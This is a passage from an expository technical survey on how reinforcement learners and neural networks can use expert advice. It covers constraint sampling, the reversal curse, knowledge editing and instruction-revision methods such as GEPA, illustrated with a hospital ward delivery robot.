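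Mu and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulators, three of them based on real data. The table compares constraint sampling with a method that used no constraints and with an earlier algorithm that selects among learners optimistically but never eliminates any. It gives the number of episodes each of these two methods needed to reach 90% of the best observed return, as a multiple of the number constraint sampling needed.

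| Task | Candidate constraints | No constraints | Selection without elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending movies | 12 rules about variety | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Choosing algebra problems for students | 13 charts of which skills come first | over 20 | 3.0 |
| Treating HIV | 7, from the best policies for other patients | 5.5 | 27 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10, from simulated pilots of varying skill | 2.7 | 5.2 |

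The HIV test is the most informative about bad advice. The researchers worked out the best treatment policies for three groups of simulated patients and used them as constraints for a new group. All the constraints ruled out the best policy for the new patients, because they applied true claims too widely. Yet an unrestricted learner on its own needed 5.5 times as many episodes as the algorithm that combined such a learner with the constraints. The borrowed policies presumably produced better early records, which the algorithm's unrestricted learner could also learn from.

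This result depended on eliminating constraints. In the HIV and spacecraft tasks, the algorithm that never eliminated a constraint took longer than a learner with no advice, because it kept returning to inferior rules. Relying on a single rule was also risky. In the algebra task, a learner that always obeyed the strictest chart improved quickly but leveled off far below the best return.

In the long run, the algorithm provably chooses at least one learner whose constraint permits the best policy more often than it chooses any learner whose constraint doesn't. "Best" means the best that any candidate achieves. The proof assumes that every learner eventually settles on a policy, and that those allowed to follow the best policy find it. If the programmer forgets to include the unrestricted option and all the expert's rules are wrong, the algorithm can only choose the least harmful rule.

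### The price of insurance against bad advice

A learner that guards against bad advice gains less from good advice. Golowich and Moitra (2021) worked out this trade-off in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* for numerical advice consisting of a predicted Q-value for every action in every state at each step of an episode.

Their main condition is that the predictions must not undervalue the best action. If a* is the best action in state s, then

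predicted Q(s, a*) ≥ true Q(s, a*)

in every state. Golowich and Moitra call such predictions a *distillation* of the true Q-values, and they also allow small violations. Other actions may have badly wrong predictions. Those that can mislead the learner form the *fooling set* F, which consists mainly of inferior actions whose predicted values are at least as high as the true value of the best action.

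The programmer chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the cumulative regret is then at most

- √(λSAT) + √(|F| T) if the predictions satisfy the condition
- √(SAT/λ) for any predictions at all

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of time steps and |F| the size of the fooling set. Without advice, the best possible guarantee is √(SAT). Suppose λ is 0.01 and the predictions can fool the ward robot about 4 of its 64 pairings of state and route. With good advice, the bound is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 times the usual one. With bad advice, it is 10 times the usual one. A larger λ would reduce the possible loss and also the possible gain.

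Their algorithm for a single state shows where the trade-off comes from. The learner ignores the predictions for the first λT trials. After that, it moves any prediction that its trials have ruled out to the nearest value they still allow, then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If a prediction is too high, the learner tries the action and corrects the prediction. If the prediction for the best action is too low, the learner may never try that action again, so only the initial trials can reveal the mistake. The false warning about green blocks in the video games persisted for the same reason.

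The number of errors matters less than where they are. Suppose there are ten routes, of which the best is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0.95. An expert who values all ten at 0.95 is wrong about only one route, but her advice doesn't help the robot find the best one. An expert whose only error is to overrate one of the nine inferior routes can reduce regret by a factor of about ten, because the robot only has to rule out that route.

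These guarantees are of little use for long tasks. The bound for arbitrary predictions leaves out a factor that is already 100,000 in an episode of ten steps. Experts also speak in sentences, so someone would have to turn "the fast route is dangerous on a wet floor" into numbers. The theorem suggests that, when in doubt, the programmer should set these numbers too high rather than too low, although numbers that are too high for many actions enlarge the fooling set and reduce the benefit.

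### People who keep following a wrong instruction

People are often slower to correct for bad advice than these algorithms are meant to be. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, had people choose between symbols that paid off with different probabilities, and falsely told them that a particular symbol was the most or least likely to pay off. The participants followed the instruction despite their own results.

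Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and analyzed the choices of 103 people. The participants learned about three pairs of symbols over 240 trials, 80 for each pair. Before they started, they read that symbol D had the best chance of being correct, but its partner, C, was actually correct more often. Across training, they chose C over D less than half the time. They did much better on another pair with the same probabilities but no false instruction. They slowly learned to choose C more often, but in a final test without feedback, they preferred D by odds of almost 5 to 1 over F, a symbol with the same chance of being correct.

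Two explanations fit this behavior. The instruction could distort *learning*, so that people give too much weight to results that agree with it and too little to results that don't. Suppose D pays off 40% of the time, and a learner doubles its learning rate after each win with D and halves it after each loss. The estimated value of D then settles where gains and losses balance:

0.4 × 2 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × ½ × Q, which gives Q ≈ 0.73

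More trials would never bring the estimate down to the true 0.4. Alternatively, the instruction could distort only the *choice*. The learner's estimate would settle at 0.4, but the learner would add a bonus of, say, 0.3 to D whenever it had to choose.

In the best-fitting model from Doll and colleagues' study, advice distorted learning, while in the one from Tardiff and colleagues' study, it distorted choice. In a machine, the programmer can decide whether advice affects learning or choice. Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) lets advice affect only choice, so a mistake stops having an effect once the advice is removed, whereas RAEL's margin distorts the learned values themselves.

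The experiment may exaggerate how stubborn people are. Tardiff and colleagues paid all participants $20 regardless of performance, so following the false instruction did not reduce their pay, and people have little reason to expect an experimenter to lie to them. However, the researchers excluded people who did poorly on the pairs without instructions, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

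### Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge

Even correct advice can eventually limit a program. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a general form of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and found that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into programs always helped at first, but that progress later leveled off and the built-in knowledge even got in the way. General methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Early vision programs, for example, searched for edges and cylinders because researchers thought vision worked that way. Modern neural networks learn their own features and do much better. Sutton still holds this view. In a lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech (2026), he described his goal as an agent's mind that "contains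 nothing specific to the world" and learns from experience.

The objection applies to several methods for using advice. A learner that always obeys a rule cannot do better than the best policy the rule allows, however long it trains. The strictest chart in the algebra task limited the learner in this way.

However, Sutton's evidence comes from fields where researchers could keep adding computation, and often data as well. Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of his lesson, that scale is all a researcher needs, from a "soft" one, that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. The soft reading leaves room for advice where trials are scarce. ADAPT, for example, gets only about 36 weekly rewards from each heart patient, and more computation would not increase that number. Built-in knowledge also does not always get in the way. The vision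 networks that Sutton praises use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image, and this assumption has lasted because it is true of nearly all images.

Another way to handle wrong or incomplete advice is to rely on it while the learner has little experience of its own, and then gradually stop.

### Guidance that fades

*Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fading and permanent guidance in a simulation of dementia care. A robot gives a virtual patient reminiscence therapy, which involves talking about the past. Each of the 18 states combines whether the patient's last answer was relevant, irrelevant or missing, whether their mood is positive, neutral or negative, and whether they are confused. The robot can ask an easy, moderate or difficult question,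 repeat itself, explain or offer comfort. It earns reward for relevant answers, good mood and lack of confusion, and loses 200 points if the conversation ends early. A fixed rule makes it offer the patient a choice when distress or confusion persists.

The guidance came from simulator data rather than an expert's statements, so the study is a better test of fading than of expert knowledge. The researchers had the robot act at random in the simulator, used a standard program to infer a causal diagram from the records, and estimated how much each action raised the reward in each state. For example, when a patient was confused, in a neutral mood and had given an irrelevant answer, explaining earned 4.3 points more than asking an easy question. Two nurse practitioners who specialize in dementia then reviewed the diagram and found it consistent with their knowledge of dementia care. They also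 suggested improvements to the description of the patient's state, which the researchers left for later work.

On most turns, a weighted random draw decided whether the robot followed its own Q-values or the guidance:

| Learner | Weight on its own Q-values | Weight on the guidance | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| Constant guidance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Fading guidance | 0.2, rising to 0.7 | 0.7, falling to 0.2 | 0.1 |
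| Guidance only | none | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Zhao and colleagues trained the learners for 1,500 rounds of 30 conversations and evaluated them in two ways. When the robots used only their learned Q-values, the one with fading guidance did best early in training, and the one without guidance caught up later. When the robots kept following the guidance during the evaluation, it did harm. The learner without guidance earned the most reward, and the guided learners had fewer conversations with high rewards. Conversations also became shorter for the learner with constant guidance and the one with guidance only.

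One likely reason is that the guidance favors actions that raise the next reward, whereas Q-values also include rewards from the rest of the conversation. For example, a comforting remark may bring a higher immediate reward than a harder question, even though the question may keep the patient talking longer. Such guidance helps early in training but is worse than what the learner eventually discovers.

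According to the study's abstract, the guided learners earned higher cumulative rewards, but the results support only faster learning, since the unguided learner reached about the same level. Even the gain in speed may be overstated, because the guidance came from random conversations in the same simulator, and the comparison doesn't count those conversations as part of the guided learners' training. With real patients, someone would first have to collect records of such conversations or get the diagram from an expert.

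As in PIES, the guidance faded on a fixed schedule, even in states that the learner had rarely met. A programmer could instead let it fade separately in each state. If the advice counts as much as ten trials and the learner has made n trials of its own in that state, the weight of the advice is

10 / (10 + n)

The weight on the expert's advice falls to a half after 10 trials and to a tenth after 90, and it stays at 1 in a state the learner has never met. The learner would still have to try other actions occasionally, as ADAPT does, to find out if the advice was wrong.

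## Why statements are hard to write into neural network weights

When guidance is kept separate from the network, as a rule or a second set of numbers, a programmer can make it fade. Another approach is to write the statement into the network's weights, so that it shapes behavior from the start and later training can improve on it. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s with small networks whose inputs have names such as "wet floor". It is much harder in a large network that has learned its own internal description of the world.

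### Turning a rule into a unit

A neural network consists of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold called the *bias* and converts the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

activation = σ( Σ weight × input − bias )

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Hidden units* lie between the network's inputs and its outputs.

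Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, gave each rule a unit of its own. Every condition gets a weight of 4, and a rule with P conditions gets a bias of (P − ½) × 4. Suppose the ward expert says that the fast route is dangerous if the floor is wet and the parcel is heavy. This rule has two conditions, so the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6:

| Conditions that hold | Total | Activation |
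|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −6 | 0.002 |

If the expert adds "unless the flooring is non-slip", that exception gets a weight of −4 and the bias stays the same. When the other two conditions hold, a non-slip floor then lowers the total from 2 to −2. Two rules with the same conclusion need separate units. If one unit with a bias of 6 handled both "wet and heavy" and "crowded and low battery", it would also respond to "wet and crowded", a combination that is in neither rule.

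The program also connects the units to inputs that the rules don't mention, with weights close to zero, so that training can add conditions the expert forgot. Training uses *backpropagation*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error on an example, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

A network built from rules starts out confident, which makes its mistakes hard to correct. With the usual squared error, the size of the correction is proportional to

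(a − d) × a(1 − a)

where a is the output unit's activation and d is the correct answer. If a is 0.99 and d is 0, this comes to about 0.01, so the network barely changes although it is completely wrong. Towell and Shavlik used a different measure of error, *cross-entropy*, for which the correction is proportional to a − d. In this example that is 0.99, about 100 times as large.

They tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. Their data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and the rules they took from the biological literature recognized none of the promoters. Yet after training, a network built from these rules classified new sequences better than the methods that learned from examples alone. The rules were too strict, but they identified the relevant positions in the DNA and useful intermediate conclusions. The network's advantage over ordinary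 backpropagation was greatest when there were few examples.

### Advice in the middle of a game

*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) applies the same idea to a network that estimates Q-values. The learner plays a game with enemies, obstacles and rewards, and its inputs measure how much each kind of object fills each sector around it. An observer can give it advice at any time in a simple programming language. For example, the observer can tell it to move east and then north if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north.

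A program converts the advice into new hidden units and adds them to the network. For a plan with two moves, the program also adds a unit that carries information from the previous step, so that the second move follows the first. Someone first has to define words like "near" in terms of the network's inputs.

In the lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, Nandivada (2000) reports the experiment's results for four pieces of advice. The advised learners trained for 1,000 games before receiving advice and 2,000 afterwards, while the learner without advice trained for 3,000.

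| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
| Moves toward distant objects | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
| Escaping when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

Advice raised the reward by 30% to 52%. Advice about eliminating enemies led to the most captures, and advice about being surrounded led to the longest survival, so the learner was using the content of the advice. The timing of the advice made little difference to the learner's final performance. In their 1996 paper, Maclin and Shavlik also reported that a second round of advice can bring further gains.

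### Decision trees that training can adjust

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, convert a whole decision tree into a network. Each question in the tree becomes a unit

D = σ( α(w · x − c) )

where x is the list of inputs, w selects the input that the question is about, c is the threshold and α sets how sharp the decision is. One of their examples is a cart that has to balance a pole. The expert says, "If the cart is right of center, move left; otherwise, move right." Position is the first of four inputs, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and c = 0. If the cart is 2 units to the right and α is 1, D = σ(2) = 0.88. The learner then moves left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12.

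Because these probabilities change smoothly with w, c and α, ordinary training can adjust all three. The program can also grow the tree by training a deeper copy alongside it and replacing one of the tree's final actions with a new question when the copy has learned to make a clearer choice there.

The researchers tested this on the strategy game StarCraft II, with rules that one of them had written. The table shows how often the learner beat the game's built-in opponents:

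| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

The other learners, including one that had first learned to imitate the same rules, won no games in 5,000 episodes. But performance depends on the quality of the rules. In a smaller StarCraft task, randomly reversing the signs of roughly 5% to 15% of the tree's numbers cut the average reward from 8.9 to between 4.1 and 5.9.

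People without special training can also write useful trees. Fifteen participants, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two drones that had to stay close to wildfires. The score was minus the distance to the fires. The networks built from the participants' rules had a median score of −23 before training, and training improved them to −7.9. A network of the same type with random starting weights scored −87 before training and −52 after it.

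The participants chose their conditions from a menu with entries such as "If Fire 1 is to my west", each already linked to an input. The DNA rules and the game advice likewise referred to inputs with fixed meanings. If the ward robot has only a camera, none of its inputs means "wet", so no position in w is the right place for the 1. Silva and Gombolay leave inputs like camera images to future work.

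### No single unit stands for the concept

A camera robot's network may still contain something that corresponds to a wet floor, spread over many hidden units. But in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) see little reason to expect that the categories a network learns for its task will match the ones people use. They propose training a classifier for each word in the expert's vocabulary, using images or situations that people have labeled.

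They point out that such classifiers will make mistakes, and a small error rate can make a rule much less reliable. Suppose one floor in ten is wet and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both wet and dry floors. Out of 100 floors, it correctly labels 9 of the 10 wet ones as wet, but it also labels 9 of the 90 dry ones as wet. Half of the floors it labels wet are therefore dry, so a robot that avoids the fast route when the floor is labeled wet will take an unnecessary detour in half of these cases.

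A classifier also only detects the concept, without identifying which weights a programmer should change to attach a new rule to it. There may be no single place to make the change. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for such a place in language models. They trained models on made-up facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", using methods that let the models recall a fact in both directions. Then they compared a model's activations when it completed the original sentence and when it completed the reverse, "glon are less dangerous than femp".

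If a model stored a fact and its reverse as one fact, their activations should be more alike than those of unrelated facts, but they were far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell whether the difference between two activations came from a fact and its reverse or from two separate facts. For Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, it did no better than chance when the separate facts were unrelated. The models seem to have stored each direction separately, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link between them may exist.

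### A statement covers all cases, and training uses examples

The statement "The fast route is dangerous when the floor is wet" applies to 16 of the ward robot's 64 pairings of state and route. A training step for a neural network uses a batch of particular cases, and whether the network applies what it learned to other cases depends on which ones were in the batch. If the corridor was crowded in every wet-floor example, the network could just as well learn that the fast route is dangerous when the corridor is crowded.

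A programmer can deal with this by generating many varied examples from the statement. *Bridging the Gap* (Yeh, Gervasio and colleagues, 2018) did this for an agent in a game based on Minecraft. The paper turned advice into scripted, imaginary experiences and hid irrelevant parts of what the agent would see. The agent learned faster and succeeded more often. But someone has to decide what varies in the examples and what is irrelevant, because the expert's statement doesn't specify either.

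Developers can train a language model on the sentence itself instead of on examples. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small set of new texts. This trains the model to predict the words of the sentence, which is different from training it to act on them. An early experiment in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-1, Meta's first family of language models, on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included an example of the right answer to the question, and the researchers used the other 100, which had no examples, as the test.

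The researchers worded the instructions in two ways that mean the same thing. When the question came first, as in "Answer this question with this answer," the models answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. When the answer came first, as in "Answer with this when you see that question," they answered fewer than 7% correctly, which is about chance level. The 1,000 examples of how to follow such an instruction made no difference.

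On the ward, "When the floor is wet, take the quiet route" and "Take the quiet route when the floor is wet" could therefore have very different effects on a model trained on them. Llama-1 is an old model, and more recent results are more encouraging. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) is subtitled "An Instruction is Worth 100 Examples When Finetuning LLMs". Even at that rate, an instruction would be worth only a limited number of examples, whereas a rule that a program executes covers every case.

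### The reversal curse

The effect of word order on instructions is one case of what Berglund and colleagues call the *reversal curse*. A language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require going from B to A. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training text put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description. When the training text put the name first, its accuracy on such questions was zero, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

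They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on.

The usual training method offers an explanation. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so training on "A is B" raises

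P(B | A)

and nothing in the procedure directly raises P(A | B). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributed the problem partly to the training objective.

In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that Gemma-3 4B still scored near zero on reversed questions after standard training. They then showed the model a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out before training it on the full sentence, which forces it to predict A from B as well. Accuracy rose to 45% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they stopped blanking out A, accuracy fell back to zero. The model therefore needed practice in predicting A, even though the training data contained the reverse of many other facts.

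Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by training on each text twice, once forward and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, are also less prone to it, but cautions that reversing a statement doesn't always produce a valid conclusion. This matters for causal claims because a model that trains on "wet floors cause slips" should be able to answer "What causes slips?" but should not conclude that slips cause wet floors.

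### Other consequences of a changed fact

Reversal is the simplest kind of consequence. *Knowledge editing* methods, which adjust a model's weights to change one fact, face a wider range of them. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test with 5,000 edits and six kinds of questions. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

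| What the question tests | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling |
| Facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Facts of the same kind | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
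| Facts of other kinds | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The researchers tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six kinds of questions. Larger models did better, while edits to facts about well-known people and places caused more logical errors. The best method put the new fact in the model's *context*, the text the model reads before it answers, and left the weights unchanged, but it too had plenty of room for improvement.

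According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worst on questions that combine two facts, and performance generally fell further as the number of steps increased. Applying advice on a ward often takes several steps of reasoning. For example, if an expert tells a model that ward 3 now has non-slip flooring, the model should conclude that the fast route there is safe when the floor is wet, and therefore that deliveries there no longer need extra time on cleaning days.

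These results come from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better. Researchers were still studying the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

### Changes that spill over

The last two rows of the table are tests for the opposite mistake, where an edit changes facts that should have stayed the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) calls these unwanted changes "ripple effects". They happen because facts share weights.

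A small example shows how. Suppose a network calculates the value of the fast route by adding up one weight for each fact that is true. A programmer wants to lower this value by 3 when the floor is wet, the corridor is crowded and the patient is asleep. Training spreads the correction over the weights involved, so each of the three falls by 1. The value of the fast route then also falls by 2 when the floor is dry, the corridor is crowded and the patient is asleep, although the expert said nothing about dry floors. In general, if x and x′ are the inputs in the two situations,

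change at x′ = change at x × (x · x′) / (x · x)

Here that is −3 × 2/3 = −2. For a small training step, a deep network behaves in roughly the same way, but the inputs to the formula are learned features that nobody chose or named. A programmer therefore can't easily predict which situations will share a correction.

This sharing also lets a network apply a lesson to situations it was not trained on, so removing it altogether would be a mistake. The programmer can add examples of dry floors whose value should stay the same, but has to think of each kind of situation that needs this protection. Maclin and Shavlik's rule units caused less trouble because they were new and responded only to the conditions in the advice.

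### Later training can overwrite a rule

Once a statement is in the weights, further training can change it like anything else the network has learned. This is useful if the statement is wrong, and it allowed Maclin and Shavlik's learner to get rid of bad advice. But training can also erase a correct rule if the learner breaks it and gets lucky several times.

Suppose a delivery by the fast route on a wet floor earns 2, but one time in 20 the robot slips, which costs 100. The route is then worth 2 − 5 = −3 on average, and the quiet route is worth 0. The expert's warning has set the network's estimate to exactly −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each delivery without a slip moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward 2. After n such deliveries it is

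2 − 5 × 0.9ⁿ

which is greater than 0 from the ninth delivery on. The chance of nine deliveries in a row without a slip is 0.95⁹, or 63%. If the robot tries the fast route from time to time, it will therefore probably come to prefer it before its first fall.

Under Bayes' rule, the same nine deliveries are weak evidence against the expert. Their outcome is certain if the route is perfectly safe and has a 63% chance if she is right, so it multiplies the odds in her favor by only 0.63. A learner that keeps her statement as a separate hypothesis can make this calculation. The network retains only an estimate of −3 from the statement, with no record of how much evidence supports it.

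A table of Q-values has the same weakness, but its entry for a wet floor changes only when the robot makes a delivery on a wet floor. In a network with shared weights, deliveries on dry floors can also weaken the rule. If deliveries to sleeping patients through crowded, dry corridors go well, training raises the weights for "crowded" and "asleep", which also raises the fast route's value on a wet floor.

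Programmers can slow this down. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values:

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / [ 1 + (w − w₀)² ]

Here w₀ is the weight that the rule specified and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 gives a penalty of λ/2, and no move gives a penalty above λ. The penalty therefore resists gradual drift but doesn't rule out a large correction that the data strongly support. Silva and Gombolay took a more direct approach in the full game of StarCraft. After each update, they checked the learner's chance of winning and undid the update if the chance had fallen. This works in a simulator, where a learner can play as many test games as it needs.

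### Reading a fact compared with training on it

Berglund and colleagues noticed that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the model's context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared the two ways of learning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same information either as training data or as text to read before each question. They invented most of the facts, or replaced the words in real ones with nonsense, so the model couldn't have learned them before.

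| Material | Size | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 3,600 training examples | Who directed this film, if training always gave the name first? |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 facts, each in 10 examples | If femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon more or less dangerous than femp? |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, how are troff and yomp related? |
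| A system of categories | 110 categories in 2,200 documents | If gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, are gruds rony? |

The model answered almost every reversed question about the celebrities correctly when the facts were in its prompt, and almost none when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. Each question offered four names, so random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it favored names that had appeared at the end of sentences during training, whatever the question was.

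Reading also gave better results for nonsense comparisons, where the gap was smaller, and for syllogisms. In the system of categories, the fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversals, perhaps because other documents supported the same conclusions. For example, training data that contain "eagles have wings" as well as "birds include eagles" connect eagles with birds in more than one way. The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents gave only one fact, and reading hardly helped with those.

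The researchers also tested the model on a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, which is closer to an expert's instructions than facts about animals are. The model again applied the rules to new combinations better after reading than after fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

To improve training, they then had the model read the training data, write down rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and train on these as well. This raised its scores on every kind of material, often above its scores from reading alone. The added sentences contained no new information, but they stated consequences that the model had not learned from training on the original sentences. Any consequence the model doesn't write down may still be missing after training.

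The study used a single model, and neither it nor the 2026 replication with Gemma covers today's strongest models. But the failure to reverse facts after standard training has appeared in GPT-3, Llama-1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma-3, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. The gap could have been larger with realistic material, since nonsense names seemed to make reading harder.

### Kambhampati's argument

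In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati distinguishes *tacit* knowledge, such as how to recognize a face, which people can't put into words, from *explicit* knowledge, such as the rules of a game or a hospital's procedures. Deep learning succeeded with tacit knowledge, which could only be learned from examples. Kambhampati objects that researchers now treat explicit knowledge the same way. He argues that the only accepted ways to give it to a deep network are to build it into the architecture or to manufacture examples from it.

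He reports anecdotally that companies convert their operating procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He also mentions researchers who had a network learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are simple. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching colleagues. The employee might discover something the procedures leave out, but would waste a great deal of time. Systems that can't use advice can also be less safe. Surgeons' pen marks next to harmless moles easily misled a commercial system for detecting skin cancer. A doctor could have warned against this mistake if the system had been able to use such advice.

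There are ways to put knowledge into a network besides its architecture and training examples. Towell and Shavlik set a network's starting weights from rules. A programmer can also put knowledge into the training objective, such as by requiring that a learned reward rank a quiet delivery above a fast one when the patient is asleep. But the first method needs inputs with known meanings, and the second usually requires checking the requirement on particular cases, so it has the same limits as training on examples. Kambhampati's description was still close to right for large networks in 2021.

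Kambhampati raises the objection that human brains are neural networks too, and people take advice all the time, so systems that learn only from data might eventually acquire the same ability. He answers, "Perhaps," but considers AI systems to be far from that point. He sees no reason to put up with the harm in the meantime when people are willing to share what they know.

The reply has become much stronger since then. A language model learns from a vast number of examples of text, as predicted in the reply, and can then follow an instruction the first time it reads it. Explicit knowledge can therefore enter a deep network through its context, as well as through its architecture or manufactured examples. People take advice in a similar way. A nurse who hears about a wet corridor can avoid it within a minute, long before doing so becomes a habit. The example of the brain never showed that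 one sentence could produce the habit directly.

The part of the argument that still holds is about the weights. An instruction in the context affects the model only while it is there. To make the effect permanent, developers still mostly turn the instruction into training material, either by distilling it into the weights or by training on written documents. The model can now write this material itself, as in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. This removes much of the waste Kambhampati complained about, but the material may still leave something out or change unrelated behavior.

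Because language models learn from text that people wrote, they also supply much of the shared vocabulary that Kambhampati and colleagues wanted. Everyday words are easier to link to situations, because people largely agree on what those words refer to. For specialized terms, someone may have to collect separate examples. For example, a hospital's robot might need to see several cases to recognize what the staff mean by "a bad night" on the ward.

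Little has changed for networks that don't process language. The ward robot's Q-network takes in five facts and outputs two values, so it has no input for a sentence. An expert can still advise it only through its inputs, starting weights, reward or training cases, unless a separate program interprets her words for it.

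## Language models that learn from both instructions and trials

A language model can interpret the expert's words for the ward robot, or it can choose the routes itself. Suppose the model receives a description of the situation before every delivery, followed by two of the expert's statements: that slipping depends only on the route and on whether the floor is wet, and that a quiet delivery is better than a fast one if the patient is asleep but worse if the patient is awake. The model can follow both statements from the first delivery, without any training.

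But the robot also gathers evidence from trials, which may refine or contradict the statements. The model's context has limited room, and the model must take all of it into account at every decision. A developer therefore needs a way to combine the statements with the trials and make the result last. Researchers have tried four ways: keeping the lessons as a text that the model revises, training the model to act as if it had read the text, training it on documents that treat a statement as true, and having it write code for another learner.

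With each method, a developer would want to know whether the model applies the statements in new situations, whether it gives them up when trials contradict them, and whether it still follows them after training on something else. The answers can differ for the two statements because trials can refute the causal claim, but no number of safe deliveries can show that the expert doesn't prefer quiet for a sleeping patient.

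### Learning from one number

Developers often train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no expert statements. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt receives a reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and receive 1, and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25. Every word of a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75, and every word of a failed one gets −0.25.

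If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Even when some succeed, GRPO doesn't identify which words caused a failure. A sentence from an expert or a computer error message often contains that information.

### Keeping the lessons as text

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, leave the model's weights alone and improve its written instructions instead. Their program keeps a pool of instructions, which at first contains only the programmer's original, and repeats four steps:

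1. It picks an instruction from the pool.
2. It runs the model with that instruction on a few training cases, and records the model's reasoning, its score and any comments on what went wrong.
3. A language model reads the record and rewrites the instruction.
4. The program tests the new version on the same cases. If the score has improved, the new version joins the pool, and the program scores it on a separate set of validation cases.

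When the budget runs out, the program returns the instruction with the best average validation score. The comments can be messages from software, such as compiler errors, or explanations from people of the grades they gave. An expert could therefore contribute in every round.

The choice in step 1 makes a large difference. If the program always revises the instruction with the best average, it can get stuck improving one idea. GEPA instead considers every instruction that does best on at least one validation case, unless another instruction is at least as good on every case and better on some. One instruction for the ward robot might handle wet floors best and another sleeping patients, and GEPA would keep both available for revision. On four tasks, always revising the best instruction raised the average score by 6.1 points, while GEPA's method raised it by 12.4.

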